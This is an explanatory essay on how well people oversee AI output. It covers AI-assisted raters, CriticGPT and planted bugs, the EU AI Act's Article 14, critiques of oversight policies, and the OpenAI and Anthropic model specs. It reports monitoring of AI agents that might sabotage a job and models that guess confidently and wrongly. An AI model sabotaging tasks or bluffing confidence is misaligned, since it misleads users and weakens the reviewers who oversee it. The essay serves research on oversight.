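Xu and colleagues also tested early versions of both kinds of help on the uncertain items. Showing raters the AI's two most likely answers raised their individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. The catch rate didn't fall, perhaps because an unsure AI writes less convincing reasons for its wrong answers.

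Raters given subtasks got none of the 17 test items on deception right. The AI had split each conversation by topic, so a rater might get questions about gardening advice and never be asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the AI first stated the purpose of the task. Raters with subtasks were then right about 72% of the time on records of AI agents that might be sabotaging a job, compared with 61% for unaided raters.

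Jain led or co-led all three projects, so they don't independently confirm one another. But the later results are less encouraging than the first, which makes it less likely that the researchers were just finding what they hoped for.

### AI critics that help people find bugs

An AI can also help a rater by pointing out possible mistakes in an answer. OpenAI tested this when its models were much weaker than today's. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code that ChatGPT had written. It quotes a piece of the code and explains what might be wrong with it.

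The researchers needed code with known mistakes, so they paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers. The contractors also had to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept the bugs from being too easy to find. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught substantially more bugs than they did.

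CriticGPT also complained about trivial things and reported bugs that didn't exist much more often than people did. When contractors started from its comments and edited them, their reviews were more thorough than the ones they wrote alone. These reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false or trivial complaints.

This division of work is better than choosing between candidate answers because each comment is a claim about a particular line, which the reviewer can check. That fits Fok and Weld's argument. The division also has people throw out false alarms, which they did reasonably well.

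AI critics can also find mistakes in answers that people have already approved. The researchers ran one on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When people reviewed such answers again without a critic, they lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, and a persuasive criticism might sway a reader even when it is wrong. But a critic is still useful for picking out answers to review again, provided that people check its claims.

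Most of the bugs were planted, and the code was short, with no multi-file projects. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether training on the improved reviews produced a better model, which was the goal of the work.

Contractors deleted CriticGPT's comments far more readily than they added their own. If the critic misses a bug, the person editing its review will probably miss it too, as mammogram readers overlooked cancers that the AI hadn't marked. Developers who rely on a critic therefore need some reviews from people who haven't seen its comments, or they won't find out which bugs it never reports.

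## Written rules: what laws and developers require of the reviewer and the model

Employers mostly decide how radiologists, raters and programmers review an AI's work, but the European Union legally requires human oversight for some uses of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how their models should behave, including when a model should ask a question or express uncertainty.

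### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment or medical devices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and not on the reviewer. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

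| Clause | The overseer can | Example: a doctor reviewing an AI's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | She knows that it often misses small clots |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows she may accept "pneumonia" just because the AI wrote it |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 80% means |
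| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system | She can enter "clot" instead |
| (e) | Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | She can halt it safely if it starts mixing up patients |

An inspector can easily check the last two, but they only help a reviewer who has already noticed a problem. The teachers in Greece could enter any grade but still left about half of an obvious error uncorrected. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

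The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 60% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 36% of them (0.6 × 0.6). But if the second checker goes along with the first, the figure stays at 60%. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students flying alone, which is a reason to make sure the two checks really are separate.

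None of this applies yet. The rules were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed that date in an amending law that took effect on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

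### The duty to enable awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that clause (b) makes Article 14 the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They worry that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify people and only add a paragraph about the bias to the manual. The evidence suggests that this would achieve little, since Skitka's crews followed many wrong instructions even after a lesson about such errors.

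Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice isn't enough, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They also point out that the provider must enable awareness of the bias, while the deployer controls several of its causes, such as workload and training. They think courts could read Articles 14 and 26 together to give deployers a similar duty, though neither article states one.

It would be hard to prove that anyone had broken the rule. A doctor who accepts one wrong diagnosis may have been biased, or she may have examined the scan carefully and made the same mistake as the AI. Showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look at records such as the times of decisions. If a reviewer approved 200 loan refusals at four seconds each, an expert could conclude that she hadn't read them without knowing which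 ones were wrong.

Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from earlier work, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The provider has told the employer to expect every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The women's rate is only 75% of the men's, which indicates unfairness, but selecting one more woman would bring it above the threshold. The reviewer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's threshold. A court would struggle to tell whether she had deferred to the machine or used her own judgement.

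The clause could even lead a provider that fears a fine for over-reliance to design its system so that reviewers doubt everything. Reviewers would then reject some right answers, which would harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides.

European data-protection law depends more on what happens in practice. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's top court held that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on a machine's earlier output, even when a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions.

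### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that they share two flaws. They require people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people can't do well, and as a result they make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it, and when the algorithm does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

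Suppose a benefits agency is considering a system that would wrongly reject 1,000 claims a year. If its managers assume that reviewers will catch 90% of these errors, they expect 100 wrongful rejections and may think the savings are worth it. If the reviewers catch only 20%, like the doctor in the invented example, 800 wrongful rejections will remain, and the managers might not have bought the system had they known.

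Working conditions can make the problem worse. Green points out in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also warns of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

Green's first claim is well supported if it means that people miss many errors, but skilled reviewers such as experienced radiologists and programmers do catch some. His second claim is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done without a reviewer to point to, which experiments on reviewing can't show.

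### Testing reviewers before relying on them

If nobody knows whether oversight works, one option is to find out before depending on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this.

An auditor could assess human oversight with a checklist, with items such as "there is a stop button" and "the overseer has had training". This takes few resources, but a company could satisfy every item even if its reviewers catch almost no bad outputs. The auditor could instead have the reviewers oversee the system for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs, step in when they should and correct the outputs accurately. That requires people who can run such studies, and the results may not apply to another hospital or task. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running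 a test when a checklist gives an unclear result.

A test also needs a definition of success, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three levels. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the most demanding level, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. A company that needs only a safe handover shouldn't have to prove synergy, but it also shouldn't describe a handover as a check on every decision.

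The test also needs enough errors to give a reliable figure. If reviewers actually catch 60% of an AI's errors, a test with 20 errors could easily give a figure anywhere from about 40% to 80%, while a test with 100 would usually give one between 50% and 70%. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, finding 100 real errors takes about 2,000 cases with known answers. Planting errors is quicker, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own. The test should also count the right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. The company would have to repeat the test after a major update to the system or a change of staff.

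*Keeping an Eye on AI* includes a template for recording who monitors what, what information they get and what they can do about a problem. Filling it in can reveal some faults before anyone runs a test. When its developers applied it to hiring, they found that two people shared oversight in a way that could let each leave it to the other.

Green also wants experiments before an agency adopts an algorithm and monitoring afterwards, so he and his critics agree on more than it first appears. But if reviewers fail the test and the agency can keep the system by promising more training, Green's objection stands. Testing answers it only if a bad result can stop the agency from using the system or force it to find another safeguard.

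The AI Act leaves much about human oversight open, including how good it must be to comply. Technical standards are meant to fill in the details, but a European standard on human oversight was still in development in December 2025, according to the *Human Oversight Guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change as the evidence does.

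Agents are also hard to oversee because a reviewer may see an action only after the agent has taken it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent isn't effective enough, Article 14 would also require providers to design for oversight in advance. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people let most of the dangerous commands through, which suggests that asking in advance isn't enough either.

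### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

A reviewer's job is easier if the model points out its own guesses and doubts. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does the same for Claude in a document it calls a constitution. Both companies revise these texts. The versions compared here are the Model Spec of December 2025 and the constitution of January 2026:

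| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Usually attempt the task, state assumptions and say what further information would help | Read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and be honest about what it did and didn't do |
| Asking first | Ask when a wrong assumption would be too costly or the request is too unclear | Ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and pause before potentially destructive actions |
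| Uncertainty | Express doubt where it matters to the user | Convey neither more nor less confidence than it has |
| Disagreement | Don't flatter; raise concerns, then respect the user's decision | Say when a plan seems mistaken, then respect the user's decision |
| Dependence | Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the AI | Support only the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection |

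The two treat assumptions and questions similarly, and both are close to the calculation about the ten shops, in which the AI should ask if a wrong guess would do more harm than an interruption. The constitution adds that on long tasks Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting for an answer, such as making its choices clear and easy to reverse. That suits an overnight analysis, as long as somebody reads the choices in the morning.

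The Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The constitution instead calls for calibrated confidence. In practice, both should lead a model to hedge when it is likely to be wrong.

The Model Spec and the constitution differ most on dependence. The Model Spec's rule is mainly about emotional ties, while the constitution's also covers skills. Under the constitution, relying on Claude for code is fine if the person doesn't want to learn to write it. This standard is hard to apply to the students who preferred building a web page with an agent, although they knew it left them understanding less, because they might not endorse that choice a year later if they had to find a bug without help.

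### Whether models ask, and whether their confidence means anything

These documents set out how the companies want their models to behave, but the models might not behave that way. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems with one necessary fact missing and had them choose which question to ask. The best models did well on school maths but chose the right question only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Newer models may do better. The researchers also told the models that something was missing, whereas a model working on a spreadsheet with two blank cells has to detect the gap itself.

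OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on short factual questions:

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it was wrong almost three times as often as the more cautious GPT-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI argues that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" teach models to guess. When GPT-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini, so a reader still couldn't assume that an answer was right because the model gave one.

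Stated confidence is also only a rough guide in more recent models, as Shi and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer with time to check only some answers would do better to start with the least confident ones than to pick at random, but she would still need to check some confident ones.
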